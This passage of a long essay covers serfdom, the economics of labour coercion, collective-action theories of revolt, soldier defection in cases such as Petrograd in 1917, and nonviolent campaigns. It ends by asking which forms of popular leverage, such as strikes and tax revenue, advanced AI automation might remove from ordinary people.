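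Brenner's own explanation was the balance of power between lords and peasants. In western Germany, he argued, villages had managed common land together for centuries and had long practice in fighting lords over dues. In the east, lords had founded many villages more recently, and the peasants were less able to resist them. The historian Heide Wunder replied that eastern villages had strong communal institutions of their own. Brenner's argument is also circular if the main evidence that peasants were strong is that they stayed free. But if he was even partly right, organised peasants achieved more than their record in open revolt suggests, because they prevented lords from imposing worse terms.

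### Domar: free land and unfree peasants

The economist Evsey Domar thought that scarce labour could cause serfdom. He argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do no farm work cannot all exist together, although any two can.

Suppose a family can grow ten sacks of grain on land that is free for the taking. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer it ten sacks, leaving him nothing. If the government gives all the land to landowners, the family can no longer farm for itself, but the landowners still compete for its labour and bid its income back up towards ten sacks. A landowner can give the family, say, five sacks to live on and keep the other five only if the government also forbids the family to leave.

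The American North had free land and free farmers, so few people there could live on farm rents. Russia had plenty of land and a class of landowners, so its peasants lost their freedom. By 1300, western Europe was crowded and land was no longer free, so lords could live on rents without stopping their tenants from leaving.

Russia is Domar's main evidence. Its peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for about half the years between 1492 and 1595, and it gave land to the men who served it because it could not raise enough in taxes to pay them. After the conquest of the Volga began in 1552, many peasants left central Russia for better soil, and rich magnates lured others away from smaller landowners. The smaller landowners demanded a ban on peasants moving, and the government gradually imposed one because it needed soldiers and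 taxes. Domar was less certain about Poland-Lithuania, where peasants moved to Ukraine in large numbers. He could not establish whether lords imposed serfdom to stop peasants from leaving or peasants left to escape serfdom.

He also admitted that his model was of little value for England after the Black Death. He suggested that the plague had divided the landowners. Those who had lost most of their tenants wanted peasants to be free to move, so they could attract new ones, while those who had lost few wanted the opposite. Russia had a similar split, since the magnates gained from free movement. But Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars that followed his reign weakened the magnates, which left the peasants without powerful allies. England's great lords kept their power and continued to lure tenants away from other landowners.

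On Domar's account, serfdom can also end because workers become too plentiful. As population grows, wages fall towards the minimum a person needs to live. A free labourer then costs hardly more than a serf, so owning people is pointless. Lords let their serfs go "provided they stay poor". The workers are legally free but have less leverage than before, because they are easy to replace.

### Acemoglu and Wolitzky: two effects of scarce labour

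*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which scarce labour can increase or reduce coercion. An employer can spend money on "guns", meaning guards, friendly courts and anything else that harms a worker who refuses his terms. He also pays the worker when a job turns out well. If *u* is what the worker could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm he would suffer for leaving, the worker accepts any offer worth at least *u* − *g* to him, so an employer with more guns can pay less.

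Force saves an employer money each time he would otherwise have had to pay a worker, so it is worth most to an employer who wants a lot of work done well. In the model, an employer uses less force on a worker with good prospects elsewhere. Such a worker is expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort from him, rewards him less often and saves less by threatening him.

When workers become scarce, they produce less grain in total, and its price rises. Each worker's effort is then worth more, which makes coercion more profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect. But scarcity also raises wages outside the lord's estate, for instance in towns, which gives workers better alternatives and makes coercion less profitable (the outside option effect). Coercion increases if scarcity adds more to the value of what a worker produces than to what he could earn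 elsewhere.

This example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. Suppose a guard costs a lord 8 shillings a year and makes leaving dangerous enough that the lord can pay his serf one shilling less for each hard task. The number of hard tasks the lord wants equals the value of the serf's output minus what the serf could earn elsewhere, both in shillings. Before the plague, the serf's output is worth 30 shillings and he could earn 20 in a town, so the lord wants ten hard tasks. The guard saves the lord 10 shillings at a cost of 8, so he is worth hiring.

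| Situation | Value of output | Earnings elsewhere | Difference | Lord's net gain from the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 30 | 20 | 10 | +2 |
| Only the price of grain rises | 34 | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| Only earnings elsewhere rise | 30 | 28 | 2 | −6 |
| Both rise, with strong towns nearby | 34 | 28 | 6 | −2 |
| Both rise, with weak towns and high demand for grain | 40 | 22 | 18 | +10 |

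The lord dismisses the guard if there are strong towns nearby, but keeps him and would probably hire another if the towns are weak and the grain trade is booming. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think something like this separated western Europe from eastern Europe. Eastern towns were few and weak, and western Europeans were buying a lot of eastern grain.

Escape also helps a serf less if most other employers use force. A runaway who cannot reach a free town may end up with another lord who has guards. Each lord who hires guards therefore weakens the position of serfs on other estates as well as his own.

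Klein and Ogilvie tested the effect of labour scarcity within Bohemia, where serf villages lived under broadly the same laws. Using data on more than 11,000 villages in 1757, they found that lords demanded more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to people. They conclude that economic conditions helped shape serfdom, although politics mattered too. Their finding supports Domar's argument, at least for a place where lords already had the power to coerce.

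The model describes how much coercion an employer would want to pay for when the law lets him use it. It cannot show how lords got that power, whether they will persuade a king to hunt down runaways, or whether villagers will help him. English landowners obtained the Statute of Labourers, but serfdom ended there anyway. Brenner also doubted that towns did much for serfs, because the towns were small and their leading citizens often sided with landowners. The most likely answer combines the theories: grain prices and town wages affected how much lords stood to gain from serfdom, while the lords' unity and the peasants' strength affected whether lords could impose it.

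### Everyday resistance

Henry Knighton, a chronicler of the time, complained that workers "served their masters worse from day to day" after the Statute of Labourers. The political scientist James Scott calls such behaviour everyday resistance, which includes evasion, foot-dragging, sabotage and desertion. These acts need no leader and give an army no crowd to attack. Freedman credits Scott with changing the thinking of historians, who had often assumed that peasants accepted their position if they did not revolt.

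Scott developed the idea while living among rice farmers in Malaysia, whose experience also gives reason to doubt how much such resistance can achieve. Large-scale farmers there were hiring combine harvesters, which took away work that poorer villagers depended on. Women who transplanted rice seedlings by hand tried to boycott farmers who used the machines, but the boycott collapsed when the farmers threatened to bring in outside labourers. Freedman accepts that this kind of resistance could arguably only delay the end of the small farmers' way of life.

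Scott's later work includes more consequential examples. In the First World War, so many Russian soldiers deserted that the army fell apart, which opened the way to the revolution of 1917. The wish to survive was enough to make them desert, without a shared ideology.

Other critics say that Scott's approach hides how often peasants cooperated with their superiors and how divided they were among themselves. Motives are also hard to judge. Alice Redhed may have been defying the ruling class or may just have wanted better pay. Her motive matters little for measuring leverage, since her employer lost a harvest worker either way.

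The same tactic could have very different results. English workers who left a bad employer usually found another who wanted them, and together they made the wage laws unworkable. Villagers who fled together in Tokugawa Japan may have helped to bring taxes down. Many Russian peasants also left, but the government responded by binding those who remained. In Malaysia, farmers could replace harvesters with machines and threaten to replace planters with outsiders. Everyday resistance therefore seems to work best when rulers need the people who resist, cannot easily replace them and cannot stop them from leaving.

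### Russia, 1861

By the 1850s Russian landowners held more than twenty million serfs, whom they could flog, sell or exile to Siberia. The original justification was that serfs supported nobles who served the tsar, but nobles had not been required to serve since 1762. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen argue in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015) that growing fear of peasant revolt made emancipation unavoidable, even though serfdom was still profitable for landowners.

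Russia's defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 made the question of serfdom urgent. On 30 March 1856, Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that serfdom could not last as it was, and that they should start ending it "from above" before the serfs ended it from below. *Abolition of Serfdom*, which quotes the speech, notes that histories of the period give fear of revolution as the main concern.

Alexander had a reason to exaggerate the danger of revolt, since he wanted nobles to give up their serfs, but Finkel and colleagues point out that his private reactions to official reports show the same fear. The Crimean War gave him another motive because, according to History Today's *The Emancipation of the Russian Serfs, 1861*, serfdom had failed to supply the quality of soldier that Russia needed. The two motives are hard to separate, because the state relied on peasants to fill the army it needed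 to control them.

The emancipation of 1861 gave serfs personal freedom at once, but most of the land they farmed still belonged to the landowners. If a landowner agreed to sell, the state lent the peasants the money, and they had 49 years to repay it. The members of each village commune were jointly responsible for the debt, and a peasant could not leave without paying off his share. Peasants could instead take a quarter of the maximum allotment free, if the landowner agreed. Those who neither bought land nor took the free allotment had to keep paying their former owner or working for him.

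Alexander had hoped that the reform would prevent unrest. To test whether it did, Finkel and colleagues coded about 3,600 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871. They compared landowners' serfs with peasants on state land, who had gained greater legal freedom decades earlier. If a bad harvest or a change in record-keeping affected both groups equally, the comparison would cancel it out. The records come from Soviet historians looking for class struggle, but they wanted to find it among all peasants, so their bias probably does not explain the difference between the two groups.

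In 1861 and 1862, serfs and former serfs refused to work, pay or accept the terms of the reform about eight times as often as before. The study found no significant change among state peasants. In Saratov province, around 9,000 peasants refused to cultivate their landlords' fields. The government used more than eighty regiments to put down unrest across the empire. From 1863 to 1871, refusals by former serfs fell to 21 per cent below the pre-1861 rate, but disturbances were larger and more likely to bring out troops.

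The way the government carried out the reform helps explain the anger. *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, by Finkel and Gehlbach, explains that the government had few officials outside the provincial capitals, so it relied on the nobles who stood to lose. Landowners drew up the charters that fixed each village's land and payments, and peasants had refused to sign about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863. The tsar's promise had also raised the former serfs' hopes. They compared their new terms with what they thought he had granted, and many believed the nobles were cheating them. Unrest over the reform was worst where the soil was good enough to be worth fighting for, and where peasants already organised their work through the commune.

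Fear of revolt thus helped Russian serfs win emancipation, although the government mostly sent soldiers against those who rebelled over its terms. The government still needed peasants to pay taxes and serve in the army, and landowners still needed them in the fields. This gave both a reason to make concessions, but also a reason to keep peasants in debt and tied to their communes. In the Baltic provinces, the government had freed the serfs between 1816 and 1819 without giving them land, so they had to keep working for their former lords as hired labourers.

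Most of the gains peasants made in England and Russia depended on lords needing their labor, though the second serfdom shows that this need did not guarantee freedom. A lord who had no use for workers would have no reason to chase runaways or offer peasants better terms to stay.

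## Why does a small ruling group usually beat a large population?

The slaves of Saint-Domingue vastly outnumbered their masters, and medieval lords had far more tenants than armed followers. But greater numbers help only if people act together, and each member of a large population has good reasons to let somebody else go first. A ruling group is easier to organise because it is small, and it can pay others to fight for it. It depends on the people it pays, however, and rulers have fallen when their soldiers refused to shoot or decided to rule for themselves.

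### Why one person stays at home

The economist Gordon Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, argued that a person who joins a revolt hardly changes the result but risks serious harm. Suppose a serf is deciding whether to join ten thousand others. If they would win without him, he will be free even if he stays home, whereas joining a revolt that fails only gets him punished. His choice affects his freedom only if the two sides are so evenly matched that one more man decides the outcome.

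Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, reduce the argument to a formula. Let *V* be what success is worth to the serf, *p* the chance that his joining decides the result, and *C* the cost he can expect from joining. Then:

Gain from joining = *pV* − *C*

Here is an example with invented numbers. Freedom is worth 1,000 shillings to the serf, and his joining has a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the revolt's outcome, so *pV* is 0.1 shillings. Joining also carries a one-in-20 risk of a punishment he would pay 1,000 shillings to avoid, so *C* is 50 shillings. He is therefore 49.9 shillings better off staying home.

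Making the serf more miserable barely changes his incentive to join. If freedom were worth twice as much to him, joining would gain him only another tenth of a shilling. Being sure the revolt will win doesn't give him a reason to join either, since he can leave it to the others. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, considers the most robust part of Tullock's work to be the claim that how badly people live does not determine how likely they are to overthrow their ruler.

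Private rewards can persuade a serf to join a revolt. If the leaders promise 200 shillings' worth of land to everyone who fights, and the serf thinks the revolt has an even chance of succeeding, the promise is worth 100 shillings to him and he should join. Tullock therefore expected rebels to be people who hoped for office or property, though he allowed that some would take small risks for the fun of it. Rulers can also use private incentives to discourage revolt. In Econlib's words, a ruthless government can "individualize the costs" by punishing those who take part.

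The same reasoning explains why defending a regime is easier than attacking it. A lord with twenty armed men pays each of them out of his rents and can dismiss any who don't fight, so he doesn't have to rely on their public spirit. Tullock concluded that a dictator has little to fear from crowds and a lot to fear from senior officers and officials, who are few enough to conspire and can each expect a large share of the gains.

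Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, objects that the argument works only for selfish people. Tullock thought concern for the common good would make little difference, because a tiny chance of affecting the outcome would shrink that benefit too. But the benefit to everyone can be large enough to make up for the tiny chance. If the revolt would free 100,000 serfs, and each values freedom at 1,000 shillings, one chance in 10,000 of deciding the result is worth 10,000 shillings in all. A man who cares about each stranger only a hundredth as much as himself would count that as 100 shillings, twice his expected cost, so he should join.

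Tännsjö's arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the chance that one person tips the balance, which can be far smaller than one in 10,000. When the princes' cannon opened fire at Frankenhausen in 1525, one more peasant would have made no difference. Tännsjö answers that people in a revolt do different jobs, and that someone may be crucial to a small group that is crucial to a region. This is plausible for a gunner or a messenger, but less so for one of thousands of men with pitchforks.

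Peasants did rebel, and they elected captains and coordinated marches, so Tullock's formula leaves something out. Part of what is missing may be social pressure within the village. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work Tullock built on, thought such pressure could get people to act together only in groups small enough to meet face to face. A man who stayed at home while his neighbours marched would have to live among them afterwards. This pressure is much weaker between districts, which may be why bands that were united locally made separate peaces in 1525.

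Larger revolts need an organisation that can reward people and punish shirkers. Courtois and colleagues describe the political scientist Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, where peasants in two provinces rose against the French in 1930–31 during a famine. A worse famine there around 1900 had killed 30,000 people without causing widespread protest. Popkin attributed the difference to more than 300 Communist organisers. Groups like theirs helped members in court cases and got their rents reduced, and gave nothing to people who did not join. But this doesn't explain why anyone took the risk of building the organisation before it had any rewards to give.

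### How one person can stop a riot

Everyone in Tullock's formula faces much the same choice. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows what can happen when people have different thresholds, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must already have joined before he will.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with no repeats. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. The process continues until all 100 are rioting.

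If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as rioting radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Averages can mislead in the same way. In another of Granovetter's examples, the average threshold is 25, with most people fairly close to it. About six people riot if the spread (the standard deviation) is a little under 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is slightly larger.

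This gives rulers an advantage, because rebels need an unbroken chain of people, each willing to follow the ones before, and a single gap stops them whether or not the ruler knows where it is. Granovetter also considers crowds of 100 gathered at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. In 37 per cent of crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14 per cent one person starts and nobody follows. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the city as a whole is ready to riot. Similar luck could explain why one medieval village rose and the next, with the same lord and the same dues, did not.

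Nobody has measured the thresholds of a medieval crowd. Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given, so it doesn't explain why a person would join a revolt after 2 others have joined instead of 40. Fear of punishment is an obvious reason, and a ruler may stop a revolt as effectively by frightening everyone a little as by keeping them content.

### Why revolutions surprise people

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, adds that people hide what they think, which he calls "preference falsification". People who dislike the government weigh the discomfort of lying about their views against the punishment for speaking out, and the punishment looks worse while the opposition seems weak. Because people hide their views, nobody knows how many others feel the same.

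In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 900 hate the ruler, but each of them will say so only after 100 others have. Nobody speaks out, so the ruler looks popular. Then a chance event, perhaps a funeral or a bread shortage, brings 100 of them into the streets to protest. The other 800 are now willing to join in, and the ruler's apparent support collapses in an afternoon.

In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the shah would survive. That December, weeks before the shah fled, aides were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out.

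Kuran's theory is better at explaining why revolts surprise people than at predicting them. People who hide their hatred of a ruler look content, so an observer cannot easily tell which quiet country is about to revolt. A long period without revolts is therefore weak evidence that a ruler is safe.

A crowd of 900 still has to get past the guards. Apolte points out that models like Granovetter's and Kuran's cannot explain why a ruler leaves office unless the size of the crowd affects the loyalty of the people around him. In 1917 many observers thought Tsar Nicholas II was safe because they believed that the army was loyal and that no revolution could succeed without it.

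### The garrison that changed sides

On 23 February 1917, by the old Russian calendar, women textile workers in Petrograd, the Russian capital, went on strike and marched for bread. Within two days at least 200,000 people had stopped work. The British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". The Tsarina dismissed the strikers as hooligans who would probably have stayed at home if the weather had been colder.

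Petrograd had a garrison of at least 160,000 soldiers. Most were recent recruits or men recovering from wounds, living in overcrowded barracks, and few wanted to go to the front. On the evening of 25 February the tsar, at army headquarters hundreds of miles away, ordered the city's commander, General Sergei Khabalov, to end the disorders the next day.

At first the soldiers obeyed. On 26 February the training unit of the Volynsky regiment fired on a crowd in Znamenskaya Square and killed about forty people. A company of the Pavlovsky regiment mutinied that afternoon to protest the shooting. As in Granovetter's riot of one, nobody joined in, and the authorities arrested the ringleaders.

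That night a sergeant in the Volynsky regiment, Timofei Kirpichnikov, persuaded his comrades not to fire on civilians again. In the morning they defied their commander, and someone shot him dead. They could now expect execution unless the mutiny spread, so they ran to the neighbouring barracks and urged other regiments to join them. By one count, about 67,000 soldiers had done so by evening, and nearly the whole garrison by 1 March. Khabalov had perhaps 2,000 men left.

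The tsar sent troops from the front, but they never attacked the city. His senior generals then advised him to abdicate, mainly because they hoped a government led by parliamentary politicians would restore order and keep Russia in the war. He gave up the throne on 2 March, seven days after the women's march, ending his dynasty's 304-year rule.

Events in 1905 suggest how much the soldiers mattered. Russia had just lost a war, strikes had stopped the railways, and peasants were burning manor houses. Some troops mutinied then too, but most of the army stayed loyal. When workers in Moscow took up arms that December, the government did not trust the local garrison, so it sent a guards regiment from St Petersburg, which crushed the uprising with artillery. Nicholas II granted a parliament but kept his throne. The strikers of 1917 could not have beaten an obedient garrison either. They won because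 the soldiers chose to join them rather than shoot them.

Tullock's argument explains the second day of the mutiny better than the first. Once Kirpichnikov's men had rebelled, spreading the revolt was the best way to save themselves. It is less clear what they stood to gain personally by refusing to shoot, though they may have hoped to avoid the front. Private gain may better explain what followed. *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution* (Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton, 2023) applies Tullock's theory to October 1917, when the Bolsheviks took power from the politicians who had replaced the tsar. The Bolsheviks were a disciplined party that could expect to fill the government's posts.

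### The Mamluks of Egypt

Soldiers may sympathise with a crowd, so some rulers have recruited soldiers who have nothing in common with it. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers bought boys from abroad, often Turks from the steppe, and raised them as cavalry. They were called Mamluks, which means "owned". They converted to Islam, and their masters usually freed them after years of training. A Mamluk might receive the revenue from an estate, but it went back to the state when he died, and in principle his sons could not become Mamluks. A soldier with no local relatives and nothing to pass on seemed unlikely to start a dynasty.

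Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, did not trust his relatives, so he bought around a thousand enslaved boys to train as soldiers, known as Mamluks, and housed them on an island in the Nile. He died in 1249 while Louis IX of France was invading. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave herself, hid his death and ran the war with his commanders. In 1250 the Mamluks played the leading part in defeating the crusaders, and the Egyptians captured Louis.

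When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne, he began replacing his father's senior Mamluks with his own men. The Mamluks murdered him on 2 May 1250. They put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, then replaced her with one of their own officers. For a while they kept a child from the old dynasty beside him to make the new government look legitimate. In 1260 their army defeated the Mongols in Palestine, which improved their reputation more than the child's presence had.

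The Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. They kept buying and training boys from abroad, and for most of that time a man generally had to have been a slave to reach the highest ranks. Forty-seven sultans ruled in 267 years, an average of less than six years each, and many lost power to other Mamluks. This fits Tullock's view that the people closest to an autocrat are his greatest danger.

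The people of Egypt gained nothing comparable. Arab tribes in Upper Egypt rose in 1253 because they objected to rule by former slaves, and Mamluk cavalry defeated them. Peasants went on paying rent and taxes to soldiers who did not share their language or origins. By relying on foreign soldiers, the sultans had reduced the risk that troops would sympathise with the crowd, as they later did when Nicholas II fell. But the sultans still depended on armed men who could act in their own interest. When such men mutiny, they remove the ruler without giving the population any say in who comes next.

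### What modern campaigns achieved

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns, which used methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019. The count covers campaigns that tried to remove a national leadership, drive out an occupier or create an independent state. Full success means that a campaign achieved its goal within a year of its peak. The percentages for 1900–2019 are based on the 565 campaigns that had ended.

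| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Defection is central to Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation. They argue that soldiers and officials are more willing to shoot armed rebels than unarmed demonstrators, and that shooting the unarmed often turns more people against the government. Changing sides is also safer for them if the other side is not trying to kill them. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators, and President Slobodan Milošević lost power. Large movements have an advantage because they include more people whom soldiers, officials and business owners know or depend on.

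The choice between violence and nonviolence may not explain all of the difference. People might choose peaceful methods where they already expect soldiers to hesitate, and take up arms where they have seen massacres. Peace Science Digest reports that 68 per cent of violent campaigns between 1955 and 2013 faced mass killings, compared with 23 per cent of nonviolent ones, but the violence may have either provoked the killings or been a response to them. Chenoweth answers that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of regime, its military strength and how much repression it uses. That strengthens the finding, but a particular army's willingness to shoot is hard to measure in advance.

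The figures also leave out discontented populations that never organised, because they include a campaign only after many people have overcome the problems that Tullock, Granovetter and Kuran describe. So small ruling groups do usually beat large populations, but mostly by preventing mass campaigns from forming. The unarmed mass campaigns that did form between 1900 and 2019 won about half the time.

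That advantage has been shrinking. Up to 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34 per cent did in the 2010s. Governments may have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Recent movements have also relied on street protests, which disrupt a government less than a general strike does.

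Defection can still be decisive. In Bangladesh in August 2024, after security forces had killed hundreds of protesters, the army decided not to fire on crowds defying a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day.

### Broken states and breakaway elites

Soldiers are more likely to desert a government that is already failing. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol compared the social revolutions of France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China in the first half of the twentieth century. Courtois and colleagues quote a definition of social revolutions as "rapid, basic transformations of a society's state and class structures".

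Skocpol argued that in each country the state broke down before the peasants could win. Stronger rivals abroad forced the government to find more money and soldiers, but landowners could block the reforms it needed to get them. Its administration and army then collapsed. Peasants had resented their lords for centuries, and now there was nobody to stop them from revolting. How far the revolts went depended on whether villages were used to running their own affairs.

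France is the clearest case. The crown had borrowed heavily to fight Britain, and by 1788 it was almost bankrupt. Nobles resisted new taxes and insisted that the king summon the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. While the king and the assembly struggled for power in the summer of 1789, peasants attacked manor houses and burned the records of what they owed. On 4 August the assembly declared feudalism abolished. It made peasants buy out many of the dues, but they largely refused to pay, and in 1793 the government cancelled the remaining dues without compensation. French peasants had failed in 1358, when nobles could still raise an army against them, but by 1789 the lords had no dependable army.

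Iran fits Skocpol's theory less well. The shah had not lost a war, his government was not bankrupt, and his army was large and well equipped. Strikes and enormous demonstrations weakened his government, and in February 1979 the generals declared the army neutral. Skocpol later conceded that Iranians had deliberately made their revolution. State breakdown often gives a population the chance to overthrow its rulers, but a movement can sometimes cause the breakdown itself.

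The scholar Peter Turchin puts more emphasis on leaders. He argues that poor and angry people do not bring down governments until "counter-elites" organise them. These are educated or well-connected people who expected a place at the top and did not get one. Turchin thinks a society is in danger when it produces far more people who expect such places than it has places to offer, and he notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were all lawyers. He expects AI to create more counter-elites by taking work from graduates, particularly lawyers.

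*Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by Timothy Heath of the research institute RAND, cites a figure from Turchin and the political scientist Jack Goldstone. About 75 per cent of past societies with both falling living standards and too many would-be elites ended in some form of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution. Heath adds that elites can usually manage popular discontent as long as they stay united. The percentage depends heavily on which societies are counted as having had both problems, and historians can more easily decide that a society had them when they already know that a civil war followed. Political collapse also does not necessarily mean that the population won.

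Some earlier revolts support Turchin's argument. The minor nobleman Verntallat led the Catalan serfs, and Zhu Yuanzhang relied on scholars from landowning families. But in Saint-Domingue, most of the leaders came from among the enslaved people themselves. A few of these leaders had been free before 1791, though none was a disappointed candidate for high office. Elite leaders also have their own aims, and Zhu's advisers helped him build an empire in which peasants still paid rent.

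### Cheap weapons and costly ones

George Orwell suggested in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atomic Bomb* that the history of power is largely a history of weapons. He argued that a few people can dominate the rest when the best weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He considered muskets, rifles and longbows democratic, and tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical. He feared that the atomic bomb would leave two or three giant states ruling the world, with nobody able to overthrow them.

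Orwell was mainly concerned with whether people could fight the state. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski made a related argument about the state's need for soldiers. He compared societies by their "military participation ratio", the share of the population that the state uses for war. A ruler who needs most men to fight has to keep them reasonably content, so wealth and privilege tend to spread. A ruler who needs only a few expensive knights can take heavily from everyone else and share the proceeds with the knights.

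*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a recent LessWrong post, recounts a common explanation for the rise and fall of popular government. Armoured horsemen needed long training and costly equipment, which favoured aristocracies. Guns then gave the advantage to large armies of ordinary men, until a knight could no longer count on putting down a peasant revolt. The post suggests that drones and other smart weapons may shift the advantage back to the few.

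Parts of the historical record fit this explanation well. Swiss farmers and townsmen kept the Habsburgs out with pikes and halberds, and the former slaves of Saint-Domingue used muskets to hold off European armies. The Mamluks, who were costly armoured specialists, dominated a large farming population for more than 250 years.

England does not fit the idea that cheap, effective weapons bring ordinary people political power. Longbows were cheap, and in 1363 Edward III ordered able-bodied men to practise archery on feast days. English archers helped to destroy armies of French knights at Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt. Yet serfdom survived Crécy and Poitiers, and the rebels of 1381 had bows and lost. In 1430, fifteen years after Agincourt, Parliament took the vote in county elections away from anyone whose freehold land was worth less than forty shillings a year. One commenter on the LessWrong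 post objects more broadly that infantry with bows, pikes and guns could beat knights by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries.

Another commenter points out that Athens' power rested on the trireme, a warship that needed about 170 rowers. On Orwell's view, triremes should have favoured the rich because they were expensive. But most of the rowers were poor citizens, and an Athenian critic of democracy in the fifth century BC admitted that it was fair for the poor to have more say because they powered the ships. Andreski's argument explains Athens better than Orwell's, although Corinth also had a fleet of triremes and remained an oligarchy for most of that century.

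Russia is a difficult case for both of them. From 1705 Peter the Great conscripted peasants in huge numbers and gave them muskets, yet serfdom grew harsher for decades afterwards and lasted until 1861. The government avoided the danger of arming peasants by keeping its soldiers away from the villages. A conscript ceased to be a serf when he joined, and he served for life or, from 1793, for 25 years, so the many soldiers who were peasants' sons had little to do with peasants any more.

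In 1874 Russia switched to shorter military service for men of all classes, so the Petrograd garrison of 1917 was full of men who had recently been peasants and workers and who expected to go home if they survived. These men probably refused to shoot because of their connection with the people in front of them. Their weapons can't explain the refusal, because Russian infantry had carried firearms for more than two centuries.

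The success of unarmed campaigns is probably the strongest objection to Orwell's argument. Nonviolent movements did best in the 1990s, when governments had tanks, helicopters and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. Armed rebels, who could buy cheap automatic rifles, did worse than unarmed crowds. Expensive weapons such as tanks protected a ruler only if their crews were willing to fire them, a limit that would disappear if AI could operate the weapons instead.

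## Which of the people's means of pressure would advanced AI remove?

AI could weaken other pressures on rulers besides soldiers' refusal to obey. People can stop working, withhold taxes or avoid military service, and officials can carry out orders slowly. Rebels need some secrecy to organise, and people who can leave can bargain by threatening to go.

Withholding something hurts a ruler only if he can't replace it in time, so AI could remove this pressure without doing a job as well as people do. A government facing a general strike might put up with badly run trains and hospitals for a month if machines kept the electricity on until the strikers ran out of money.

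### Work

Strikes would become harmless only if machines ran everything a state can't go without for more than a few days, including power, water, food and transport, and also repaired each other.

AI has advanced fastest at work that people do on a computer. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

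An AI that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to run a power grid. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent success rate would take many more tasks, though METR expects a similar trend at that level. METR also found that performance drops substantially when testers judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. Even if a model can write the control software for a pumping station, a person or a robot still has to replace the pump.

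Job figures show no collapse in the demand for people. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent. One economist, Carl Weinberg, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work already had it. Others were alarmed. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Hourly wages had risen by 3 per cent and prices by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. Investment in AI helped manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs.

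Employers still pay many people to work, which suggests that machines cannot yet do most jobs more cheaply. But having a job does not guarantee leverage, as Borretti's imaginary strike by podcasters illustrates. Leverage depends on who does the essential work, and people still did most of it in late 2026.

### Taxes

A government could ignore a tax strike if its revenue came from the profits of automated companies. The United States was far from that in fiscal year 2024, when income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue and corporate taxes about a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues expect the balance to shift as AI does more of the work. A government that earned little from its citizens' work would have less reason to keep them educated and productive. Some oil-exporting states already depend less on their people than most governments do.

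The leverage that comes from funding a government would move to whoever paid. If five AI companies supplied half of a government's revenue, their owners could threaten to withhold it, and they could agree on a plan far more easily than fifty million taxpayers could. The public would gain only if the owners wanted what the public wanted.

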